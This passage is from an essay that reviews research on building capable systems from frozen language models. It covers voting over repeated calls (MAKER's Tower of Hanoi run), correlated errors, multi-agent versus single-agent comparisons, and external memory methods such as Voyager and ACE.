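MAKER also rejects any response that breaks the required format or exceeds 750 tokens, so that it never counts as a vote. Roughly 10% of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one response, the model treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves when the rule should have left exactly one, and it repeated its reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens then in force.

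### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on a random sample of moves. Small models without special training in reasoning made errors about as rarely as the more advanced reasoning models. o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the OpenAI models they compared, but they used gpt-4.1-mini because it was much cheaper for the whole job. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives a 35% chance of success with *k* = 2 and 99.9% with *k* = 3, and they set *k* to 3.

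The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With three votes per move, the run took over three million calls. The shortest responses in the first round of voting were 256 tokens long, so the run must have produced roughly 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle at almost no cost, and models can write that code, as Pushkin and Abbé mention. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they were testing how long a chain of model calls could stay accurate. The run is impressive as a test of that, and it shows that small error rates don't make very long chains impossible. It also used a cheap existing model, as the argument about frozen models requires.

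The paper calls the result a "multi-agent advantage" because the system solved a problem that a single agent could not. That claim holds only if the single agent has to write out every move itself. Splitting the work into separate calls kept the context from growing, and voting across repeated calls filtered out random errors, but no instance added knowledge that the others lacked.

Unusually, the builders could also work out the correct answer to any move in the sample, so they could measure *p* before the run and set *k* accordingly. On a project whose answers nobody knows, *p* is much harder to estimate, and a builder who guesses too high will set *k* too low.

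### Errors that copies share

Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common. Suppose the right answer comes up only 40% of the time and the wrong calls all agree. With *k* = 3, the chance that voting picks the right answer is 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%, which is worse than a single call. Raising *k* to 10 lowers that chance to less than 2%. If the wrong calls disagree with one another, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win, because it only has to be more common than each of the others.

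A single unreliable step can make a whole chain likely to fail. If a chain has a million steps that never fail and one step where *p* is 0.4, it has a 23% chance of success, although its average accuracy is almost perfect. With ten such steps, the chance is less than one in a million. How long a chain can run therefore depends mainly on the error rate on its worst steps, and the model's average error rate is a poor guide to it.

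Even in the million-move run, the model had trouble with some moves. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the last number in a list was the top disk. In some responses, the model mistook the first number on one peg, 14, for the top disk, which was actually 2, and proposed moving disk 13 there. The correct move won the vote, but Meyerson and colleagues could find no reason why the model had trouble with that move in particular.

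They also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, they would have found at most one or two. They found many more when the scaffold accepted long responses and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both kinds. Discarding them is therefore partly meant to remove errors that several calls are likely to repeat.

Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle on which voting fails because different calls make the same errors. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red checkers start at the left of a row and *n* blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, each call received a winning strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this method failed beyond *n* = 11, which takes only 143 moves, even with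 voting.

The model usually chose a correct move but wrote down the new position wrongly. When a checker joined a long block of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out, which made the row too short. The next instance received only this faulty row, so it could not detect the missing checker. Such errors almost never happened on most moves, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and adding votes there made the wrong answer more likely to win. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

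A method called LEAD is a partial remedy. The scaffold first collects several independent answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and chooses the current move by a vote among these longer answers. A model that gets a hard move wrong may detect a contradiction a few moves later, or it may get the move right when it starts from an easier position. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone.

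The remedy has a milder form of the same weakness, because it can't correct a mistake when the first answers all agree on it. With 17 checkers on each side, 17 calls to GPT-5.2 often all gave the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 answers per move before disagreement appeared often enough to trigger the second vote. With 70 answers, GPT-5.2 succeeded 80% of the time, but a 323-move solution took about 43 million tokens.

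Their results also complicate the advice to make every step as small as possible. On the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when allowed any number of moves per call than when limited to one move per call without voting. Isolating each move protects a model from its earlier mistakes but also removes the surrounding moves that might have revealed a mistake.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone limited to frozen models. They suggest that a vote among several models might succeed where copies of one fail, but they did not test this. They also suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors. That might well work, but someone first has to find where the errors are, which is easy in a puzzle with a known solution and much harder in a research project.

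### Who divides up the task

MAKER started with a complete plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and strategies) from execution (carrying them out), and tested only execution. Cognizant likewise describes the achievement as the flawless execution of a known plan and names creative reasoning as the next step.

Meyerson and colleagues write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to be built into superintelligent systems. This is close to the claim that frozen models would be enough for AGI, but their experiment cannot support it because people supplied the strategy. A team trying to find a new treatment for a disease does not know in advance which steps to take.

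They consider whether some important problems cannot be broken into small steps. They reply that every model already runs as a long series of tiny operations on a chip, so there may be a useful level between those operations and the whole problem at which the steps can still be described in words. This hope is reasonable, but like the argument from universality, it does not provide a way to find a good decomposition, even if one exists.

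In a small experiment with multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the system find its own steps. Several instances of the model each propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. Other instances vote for the best proposal, and the process repeats on each new problem until the pieces are simple or the scaffold reaches a fixed depth. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Such multiplications are difficult for language models, so the gain is real. But methods for breaking up a multiplication are taught in schoolbooks, and the model's training data probably included many explanations of them.

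*QED* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that tries to prove open problems in mathematics. One agent, the decomposer, writes a plan that lists intermediate claims and how they depend on each other. Another writes a full proof from the plan, and two verifiers check it. If the proof fails, a regulator chooses whether to revise the proof, revise the plan, or start again with a new plan. The decomposer receives the reasons earlier plans failed, so it can avoid the same mistakes.

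*QED*'s regulator can reject a wrong strategy, which MAKER cannot do. If MAKER's strategy had been wrong, its instances would have voted for a million moves that followed it. But *QED* lacks the guarantee that MAKER gets from tiny steps, because each claim in a proof may need a long and difficult argument, and the verifiers can be wrong too. A system that could both find a plan for an unfamiliar project and execute it as reliably as MAKER moves disks would be much stronger evidence for premise 4. Multiplication with a fixed depth and a plan for one proof both fall far short of that.

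### Steps without one right answer

MAKER's scaffold counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly. That works for the Tower of Hanoi because each step has one correct move and one way to write it. If the step is to write the opening paragraph of a report, 50 instances will return 50 different paragraphs, and none will get three votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge which answers mean the same thing. This could work for short factual answers, but the judge would also make mistakes. Two equally good plans for an experiment can also differ in meaning, and they would then split the vote.

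Many of the most important steps in a long project are of this kind, such as choosing which hypothesis to test first or deciding whether a line of work is worth continuing. Several choices may be acceptable, and a bad one may look fine for weeks. A system therefore needs some way to judge these answers other than counting how often each one appears. Software projects have an advantage because tests and compilers can reject some faulty work automatically.

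*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) shows how much formal guarantees depend on the kind of error. Its mathematical model covers only erasures, in which a failed part leaves a gap and never passes on a wrong answer as if it were right. Under that assumption, a deep network of agents can have an error rate close to zero. The paper compares MAKER to this model only in structure, because MAKER's repeated sampling is random, while the checks in the mathematical model are deterministic. It excludes general debate between language models because their messages can be persuasive and are "sometimes confidently wrong".

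A worker that returns "2 coaches" has made that kind of error, and nothing in its answer reveals it. MAKER turns some hidden errors into gaps by discarding responses that are too long or badly formatted. This takes little extra compute because the scaffold only has to repeat one small step. A poor research plan can be short and correctly formatted, so this filter can miss it. If other agents accept the plan without checking it, they may add to the error instead of correcting it.

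## Whether dividing the work among instances adds ability

Agents can pass on each other's mistakes as well as catch them, so a larger group is not necessarily more capable. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run became reliable through repeated calls, but every instance in it had the same knowledge. That reliability is not enough for premise 5, which requires a group to achieve something that one instance could not achieve with the same amount of computation.

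Two theoretical arguments published in 2026 point in opposite directions, largely because they compare the single model with different things.

### An argument for specialists

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems of agents are a better route to AGI than one ever-larger model. In its simplest system, a router sends each request to one of *K* specialists, each with its own weights.

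The argument for specialists starts from a problem called the Average Trap. A developer who trains one model on many tasks has to find one set of weights for all of them. If the best weights for translating poetry differ from the best weights for reading X-rays, the compromise is somewhat worse at both. In the formula used for this argument, each task adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the compromise weights and that task's own best weights. Separate specialists avoid the penalty because each can use the best weights for its own task.

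The larger advantage is that specialists need less training data. The dimension of a task is roughly the number of independent features a learner must consider. By the estimates Liao and colleagues use, a learner's error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the dimension. The single model faces the dimension of all the tasks together, while each specialist faces only that of its own task. If these dimensions are 20 and 5, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many examples for the single model and 2⁵, or 32, times as many for the specialist. The specialists have to divide the data among themselves, but with enough data this raises their error much less than the lower dimension reduces it.

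The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The tasks are separable.** In the basic version they share no features at all. Liao and colleagues also work out what happens when they share a fraction γ. The exponent behind the advantage then shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, and the advantage disappears when the tasks overlap completely.
- **The router is nearly perfect.** For a router that is a neural network, the estimated error rate grows with the square root of *K*, so four times as many specialists mean twice as many misdirected requests unless the router gets more training data.
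- **Somebody has trained each specialist separately**, with plenty of data.

Copies of one frozen model do not meet the third assumption. A copy with the prompt "you are a translator" and a copy with the prompt "you are a radiologist" have the same compromise weights, so the penalty remains in full. A prompt can still bring out an ability that the model would not otherwise have used, but the theorem does not cover this effect. Real tasks also overlap a great deal, since reviewing a contract and writing a program both take careful reading and logic. Routing is a minor concern with copies, because a misdirected request still reaches the same model.

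The theorem better fits a collection of different existing models, such as a general language model and a model that predicts protein structures, because each has its own weights.

The comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage even when the agents are specialists. Liao and colleagues assume that the data for each task occupy a small, simple region of the space of possible inputs, but they calculate the single model's error as if it had to learn the whole space. They also acknowledge that a mixture-of-experts model matches their routing case, so a single model can already have some of the advantage of routing. They report no experiments. They attribute the failures of existing multi-agent systems to badly designed connections between the agents, which may be right but needs a test.

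### What a message can carry

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use information theory to argue against groups. They start from the fact that instances in a group work partly from each other's messages, while a single instance has everything in one context.

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages. The messages are produced from the context, possibly with some randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*). The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the number of bits by which knowing *C* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

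*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Suppose a crime has four equally likely suspects, and the full case file identifies the culprit, which takes two bits of information. One instance reads the file and sends a second instance a summary that rules out two suspects, which supplies only one bit. With only the summary, the second instance has at best a one-in-two chance of naming the culprit, however capable it is, and rewriting the summary cannot recover the missing bit.

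Tran and Kiela extend this to the chance of a wrong answer. Whoever has the full context *C* can write the same messages *M* as the group and then apply the group's method to them, so the lowest error rate achievable from *C* can't be higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

This theorem describes the best possible reader, and language models fall short of that. The number 8,633 contains all the information about its prime factors, so a message that gives them as 89 and 97 adds none. The message is still far more useful than the number to a reader who is bad at factoring. Much of the help that instances give each other works this way. However, a single instance could write the same factors in its own reasoning, so the example shows a limit of the theorem but not an advantage of using several instances.

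The theorem also assumes that all the information in the messages comes from the single instance's context. If eight instances each open different web pages, the group has seen more than any one member. The inequality then shows only that one instance with all the pages in its context could do as well as the group.

Tran and Kiela make an exception for models that use a long context badly. The group's messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does, but they can contain more than the damaged version that a single model effectively works with. Several instances that each read a short passage carefully might therefore do better than one instance that reads a long document and misses the important line.

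### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in sequence. Naming the river that flows through the birthplace of a library's architect, for example, requires finding the architect, then the birthplace, then the river. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two collections, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a group had to divide among its members. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the budget.

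They compared a single instance with five kinds of group:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and workers take them in order.
- **Subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, and workers solve them in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- **Debate:** two instances answer and then criticise each other.
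- **Ensemble:** several instances answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a further instance combines the results. These are the average percentages of correct answers over all four models and both collections:

| Thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
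| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Groups led only at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single instance had the highest average, although three of the five group designs had nearly caught up by 10,000. Groups did better with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% as a single instance on MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens. The single instance reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela prompted it to analyse possible readings of the question first, so most of debate's lead may have come from longer thinking.

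The budgets were upper limits that the systems did not always reach. With a limit of 1,000, a single instance of Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used between 200 and 300 thinking tokens, about half as many as the sequential group. For this model, the single instance outperformed the group with less computation.

The single instance and the sequential group often failed on different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 265 right both ways, 124 only as a single instance and 72 only as a sequential group. A judge that always picked the right answer when either system gave it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single instance. Picking between two runs of the same system would also give some of that gain, since a model's answers vary. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single instance was right, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in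 its final answer.

Both systems failed on the other 714 questions. The correct answer appeared in the single instance's reasoning only about 3% of the time, and slightly less often in the group's, so even a perfect judge could rarely have picked it. One would expect this from copies with the same blind spots.

Tran and Kiela tested their exception by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single instance stayed ahead. The sequential group was clearly better when they replaced 70%, and it also won when they blanked out 70%. But when they deleted tokens, the single instance was slightly ahead at the highest level of deletion, and when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, it led at every level. Real long documents are more like the text with irrelevant sentences than the text with most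 of its words replaced. The exception exists, but these tests don't show that it applies in the situations builders usually face.

### Which tasks gain from a group

Multi-hop questions are a narrow test, and a thinking model can answer them without acting in the world. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used six benchmarks in which agents have to act over several steps. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, across 260 configurations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent groups, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. Centralised groups have an orchestrator, decentralised groups debate, and hybrid groups combine the two.

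The percentages in brackets are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
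| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised (−19.2%) |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

The average over all groups and benchmarks was a loss of 0.3%, but results varied widely. Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how naturally the tasks divide. In the financial tasks, one agent could follow regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A centralised group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary,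 and messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

It is unclear how much computation the groups used. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but they also report that groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, and that centralised groups took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If the groups did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft look worse, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra searching.

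Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This seems plausible, since a good agent leaves less room for improvement and the overhead of coordination remains. But Workbench is an exception in their results, and the best group gained little on two of the three benchmarks below the threshold. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. They call the finding robust because the coefficient on the single agent's score remains significant in their strictest test. That coefficient is positive, which only means that groups also do better on tasks where single agents do well. The claim about negative returns depends on the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which does not remain significant in the same test.

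The regression as a whole predicts scores only modestly. On configurations held back from the fitting, it has an *R*² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation. A much simpler version, which includes the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents but no measure of how the agents coordinate, already reaches 0.360. The full regression does better at choosing among arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases. A builder could use it to decide whether to form a group for a familiar kind of task, but it offers little help in predicting how a group would perform on a new kind of task.

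If a single model mostly fails at tasks near the level of AGI, the 45% threshold would not rule out gains on them. But the results for web research and command-line work suggest that gains also depend on whether the task can be divided into parts that agents can work on separately.

### How groups go wrong

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Kim and colleagues build on that catalogue and sort such errors into three groups, which the earlier example of the school coaches can illustrate. A specification failure would occur if a worker's instructions did not mention the 12 staff. Misalignment between agents would occur if one worker returned the price of a single coach and the next took it as the total. A verification failure would occur if a checker approved two coaches for 142 people.

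A coordinator seems to prevent some errors but cause others. Agents left out necessary facts in 15.8% to 25.2% of baseline cases, and centralised groups reduced this to 8.3%. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what, which a single agent can't have, occurred in 1.8% of centralised cases and 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups, which have an orchestrator but also let agents talk to each other.

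Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the groups gave. Independent groups failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents. In the regression, the amplification figure had no significant direct effect on performance.

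Mixing different models might help with errors that copies of one model share, as the experiments with jumping checkers suggested. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on the web research benchmark. Under an orchestrator, the mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the strong model. In debate they scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. The test was preliminary and used one benchmark, and every mixture included models weaker than the best one available, so it doesn't settle whether several equally strong models from different companies would do better.

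### Groups with a shared library

Most of the groups discussed so far had only a few members. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents, but the total rose with every increase in group size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. These counts don't measure quality, but they do show how coordination becomes a burden as groups grow. Eight agents can form 28 pairs that might need to talk to each other, and 32 agents can form 496.

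The strongest evidence in favour of groups comes from a system that avoids these conversations. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system developed mainly at Meta. Its agents have no roles and share a library of short notes instead of writing to each other. An agent can publish a note with references to earlier ones, search the library, or open a note it already knows about. A search returns a limited number of results, however large the library is, and ranks a note higher if later notes cite it, similar to how web search engines rank pages.

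Qi and colleagues increased a group of agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from one agent to 16. The score rose from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24% to 56% on FATE-M, which asks for mathematical proofs that a program can check. By comparison, groups of 2 to 16 debating agents stayed between 28% and 32% on BrowseComp-Plus, although the larger groups used almost nine times as many tokens because every agent had to read what all the others wrote.

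Four independent agents scored 38.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. They scored 46.8% when each could keep notes but read only its own, and 55.1% when they could read each other's notes. About half of the improvement therefore came from notes that a single agent could also have kept, and the other half from sharing. In groups of eight, 24% of the correct answers relied on a note about an important document that the answering agent had never opened, so the agents were dividing the work even though nobody had assigned the parts.

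These results fit the theory better than they may seem to. A single agent took an average of 304 turns to answer a BrowseComp-Plus question, so it had far more text to keep track of than a model answering a multi-hop question in one call. The inequality also compares the messages with the full context, which no agent in the group had because each found different documents.

The study does not compare the group with a single agent given the same total computation, which is the most important comparison for premise 5. The eight agents took 205 turns each, 5.4 times as many in total as the single agent, which stopped when it had an answer. If the single agent had been required to keep searching and checking for 1,640 turns, it might have caught up, or it might have lost track of its work. Qi and colleagues do compare different groups at about equal compute. With Claude Sonnet 5, eight agents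 with a shared library answered 79.8% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and four independent agents answered 72.0%.

One of the benchmarks also suits large groups unusually well. Qi and colleagues built it by planting contradictions in software manuals, and agents had to report as many as they could find. With 128 agents, the small model found 50.9% of them, compared with 4.1% for one agent. The scoring has no penalty for false reports, so reporting more pairs of passages cannot lower a group's score. On the proofs, where a wrong answer earns nothing, going from 16 agents to 128 added less than four points.

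### When there is compute to spare

An equal-budget test helps a company decide how to spend a fixed sum. But if a government banned training and still let people run models, the chips that companies had reserved for training could run them instead, giving builders more compute to work with. A group that is no better than one instance at equal compute may still be useful if it can make good use of compute that one instance cannot use.

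On the multi-hop questions, groups still did hardly any better than a single instance. A single instance got 41.8% right with 1,000 thinking tokens, and no group got more than 42.3% with 10,000. But the agents in ScaleMAS kept improving on web research as the group grew, because there were always more pages to read and each agent could read only a limited amount. Independent agents also improved as their number grew, though they often repeated one another's searches.

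Three of the papers cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, for different points. Kim and colleagues mention that the agents used about 15 times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela cite it for the view that much of the advantage of groups comes from extra compute. Liao and colleagues use it as an example of how much a well-designed arrangement can improve performance. All three can be right if the arrangement helps mainly by putting a very large number of tokens to good use.

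The second half of premise 5 matters less than the first to someone building with frozen models. If eight instances can find and combine evidence that one instance would have missed, it makes little difference to the builder whether the gain comes from division of labour or from computation. The multi-hop questions and the proofs are a more serious problem, because extra instances soon stopped helping with both, and more chips would only have produced more attempts by the same model.

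## Memory and learning when the weights do not change

Extra attempts at a task are worth much more if each one can build on what earlier ones found. People often do better at a task after failing at it, but a frozen model starts every call with the abilities it had when its training ended. Premise 6 is that a composed system can still improve with experience by storing what it learns outside the weights.

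### Four places to keep a lesson

The simplest place to put new information is the request itself. If a builder puts three customer emails and three good replies at the top of a request, the model will usually write a fourth reply in the same style. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model computes internal numbers for every token, known as the KV cache, and keeps them until the call ends so that it can use them when processing later tokens. Each new example adds to the cache, while the weights stay the same. This is how Chang's two false equations led models to treat a minus sign as a plus. The model has the full examples, so no details are lost in a summary, but the examples take up room in the context window and have no effect after the call ends.

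A lesson can outlast the call if the system stores it as a note. After a task, the scaffold prompts an instance to write down what it learned and saves the note in a database. Many systems find notes again using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new task arrives, the scaffold gets an embedding of the task, picks the few notes with the closest numbers and pastes them into the request. A detail can be lost if the instance left it out of the note or the search did not retrieve the note.

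A skill library stores programs. An instance writes code for a task, the scaffold runs it, and code that works goes into the library with a short description. On a later task, the scaffold searches the descriptions and shows the model the best matches, which it can call from a longer program. Stored code does not degrade or get shorter, but a library can only keep what an instance can express as a program.

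An agent can also revise its standing instructions, the text at the top of every request. After one or more tasks, an instance reviews the results and edits the text. Every call includes the full text, so the scaffold doesn't need to search it, but the text must be kept short enough to leave room for the task. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises earlier methods of this kind for building a context for a single interaction, which prevents knowledge from accumulating.

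Apart from programs that the scaffold can run directly, everything in these stores has to return to the context window before it can help. The model's in-context learning, its ability to use the text in that window, therefore limits what notes and revised instructions can achieve.

### Six months in an editing job

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Patel (2025) imagines an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He gives even odds that AI will learn white-collar work this well by 2032.

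Suppose a composed system of frozen models is used to cut short clips from each episode of a show. The host approves each clip or explains what is wrong with it.

| Memory | What it would keep after six months | What it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | The latest clips, with the host's changes in full | Most of the several hundred earlier clips, which no longer fit |
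| Searchable notes | Specific corrections, such as "include the question if the answer starts with 'No'" | Corrections that the search misses because a new case looks different |
| Skill library | Programs that trim silences, add captions and export in the right format | Any judgement about which moment is worth a clip |
| Revised instructions | A style guide with the host's general preferences | Exceptions and the reasons behind them |

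In March the host rejects a clip because a joke distracts from the argument, but in May he asks for more jokes because the guest is a comedian. An instance that condenses the style guide might reduce both decisions to "use humour sparingly", which would have been wrong in May. The notes would preserve both decisions, but they would help with the next guest only if the search found the right one.

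The system would have some advantages over a human editor. It could store how many people watched every clip, and a second copy could start with the same notes. It would have more difficulty retaining a sense of timing that the host recognises but cannot put into words. The system could save pairs of rejected and approved clips as examples, but it would depend on the frozen model to identify what distinguishes them.

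### Voyager's library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of learning with a frozen model in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. Their system, *Voyager*, connected GPT-4 to the game through a software scaffold that let it act by writing code. One instance of GPT-4 proposed a task slightly beyond what the agent had done so far. A second wrote a program for the task, and the scaffold ran the program and returned any error messages. A third judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the scaffold saved the program in a library. If four rounds of coding had failed, the agent moved on to another task. For each new task, the scaffold retrieved the five most relevant programs from the library.

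Adding a program leaves the older ones intact, so Voyager largely avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages a network's existing abilities. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the methods the study compared it with.

That comparison covers the whole design. To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library, taking about 19 rounds on average, and in 11 of 12 without it, taking about 30. The library mostly saved time on tasks GPT-4 could already solve. It made more difference to AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

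The experiment shows that skills from one world can help in another, although three attempts per task is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar job, because GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft.

### A playbook built from experience

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that repeatedly rewriting an agent's lessons can destroy them. In one run of an earlier method, a model rewrote all the lessons after each step. At step 60, the text had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no lessons.

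The ACE system stores lessons as a list of separate entries and never has a model rewrite the whole list. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. A Generator attempts a task and marks the entries it found useful or misleading. A Reflector then works out what went right or wrong, and a Curator turns those conclusions into a few new entries. Ordinary code adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. The same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all three roles, so no lesson comes from a stronger model.

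In tests of ACE on AppWorld, agents wrote code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. They learned from one set of tasks and then attempted a different set.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No learning | 42.4% |
| As many worked examples as fit in the window | 46.0% |
| GEPA, which evolves a short set of instructions | 46.4% |
| ACE without the correct answers | 57.2% |
| ACE with the correct answers | 59.4% |

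In another test, ACE started with an empty playbook and attempted each test task before learning from it. It averaged 56.1%, so lessons from earlier tasks must have helped with later ones. This is good evidence for premise 6, at least where the tasks share the same apps and kinds of mistake. Much of the gain came from simply accumulating entries, since ACE still reached 55.1% without the Reflector or repeated passes through the training tasks.

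The results were worse where the agent could not tell whether it had succeeded. On a task of labelling items in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no learning. Its score fell to 67.3% when it used ACE to learn during the test without access to the correct answers. In AppWorld, code that crashes gives the agent useful feedback, but a wrong label produces no error message, so a mistaken lesson can enter the playbook and affect later answers.

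People also had to design the procedure ACE uses to write its lessons. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets agents evolve that procedure too. The contexts it produced ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

### Corrections at a simulated bank

An experiment in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) is closer to learning a job. Agents handled 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, with GPT-5.2 playing the customers. A request counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. Some also had a memory that started empty, and after each conversation they could add one rule to it in the form "when this happens, do that".

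The agents went through all 97 requests four times. In one condition, they learned only whether they had succeeded. In another, they also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model and feedback | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | No clear change | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large, success or failure only | 5 | 14 | 10.3% |
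| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | No clear change | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gained more percentage points than the weaker Mistral Large, so memory does more than compensate for a weak model. Each model also benefited from the other's rules. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% with the finished store that Sonnet had built, higher than it reached with its own rules even in round 4. Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules.

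However, the requests in round 4 were the same as in round 1, apart from variation in how the simulated customers spoke. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did more than store answers, since the rules worked in new conversations and for a different model. That excludes simple copying, but a rule that works for different models can still apply to only one situation.

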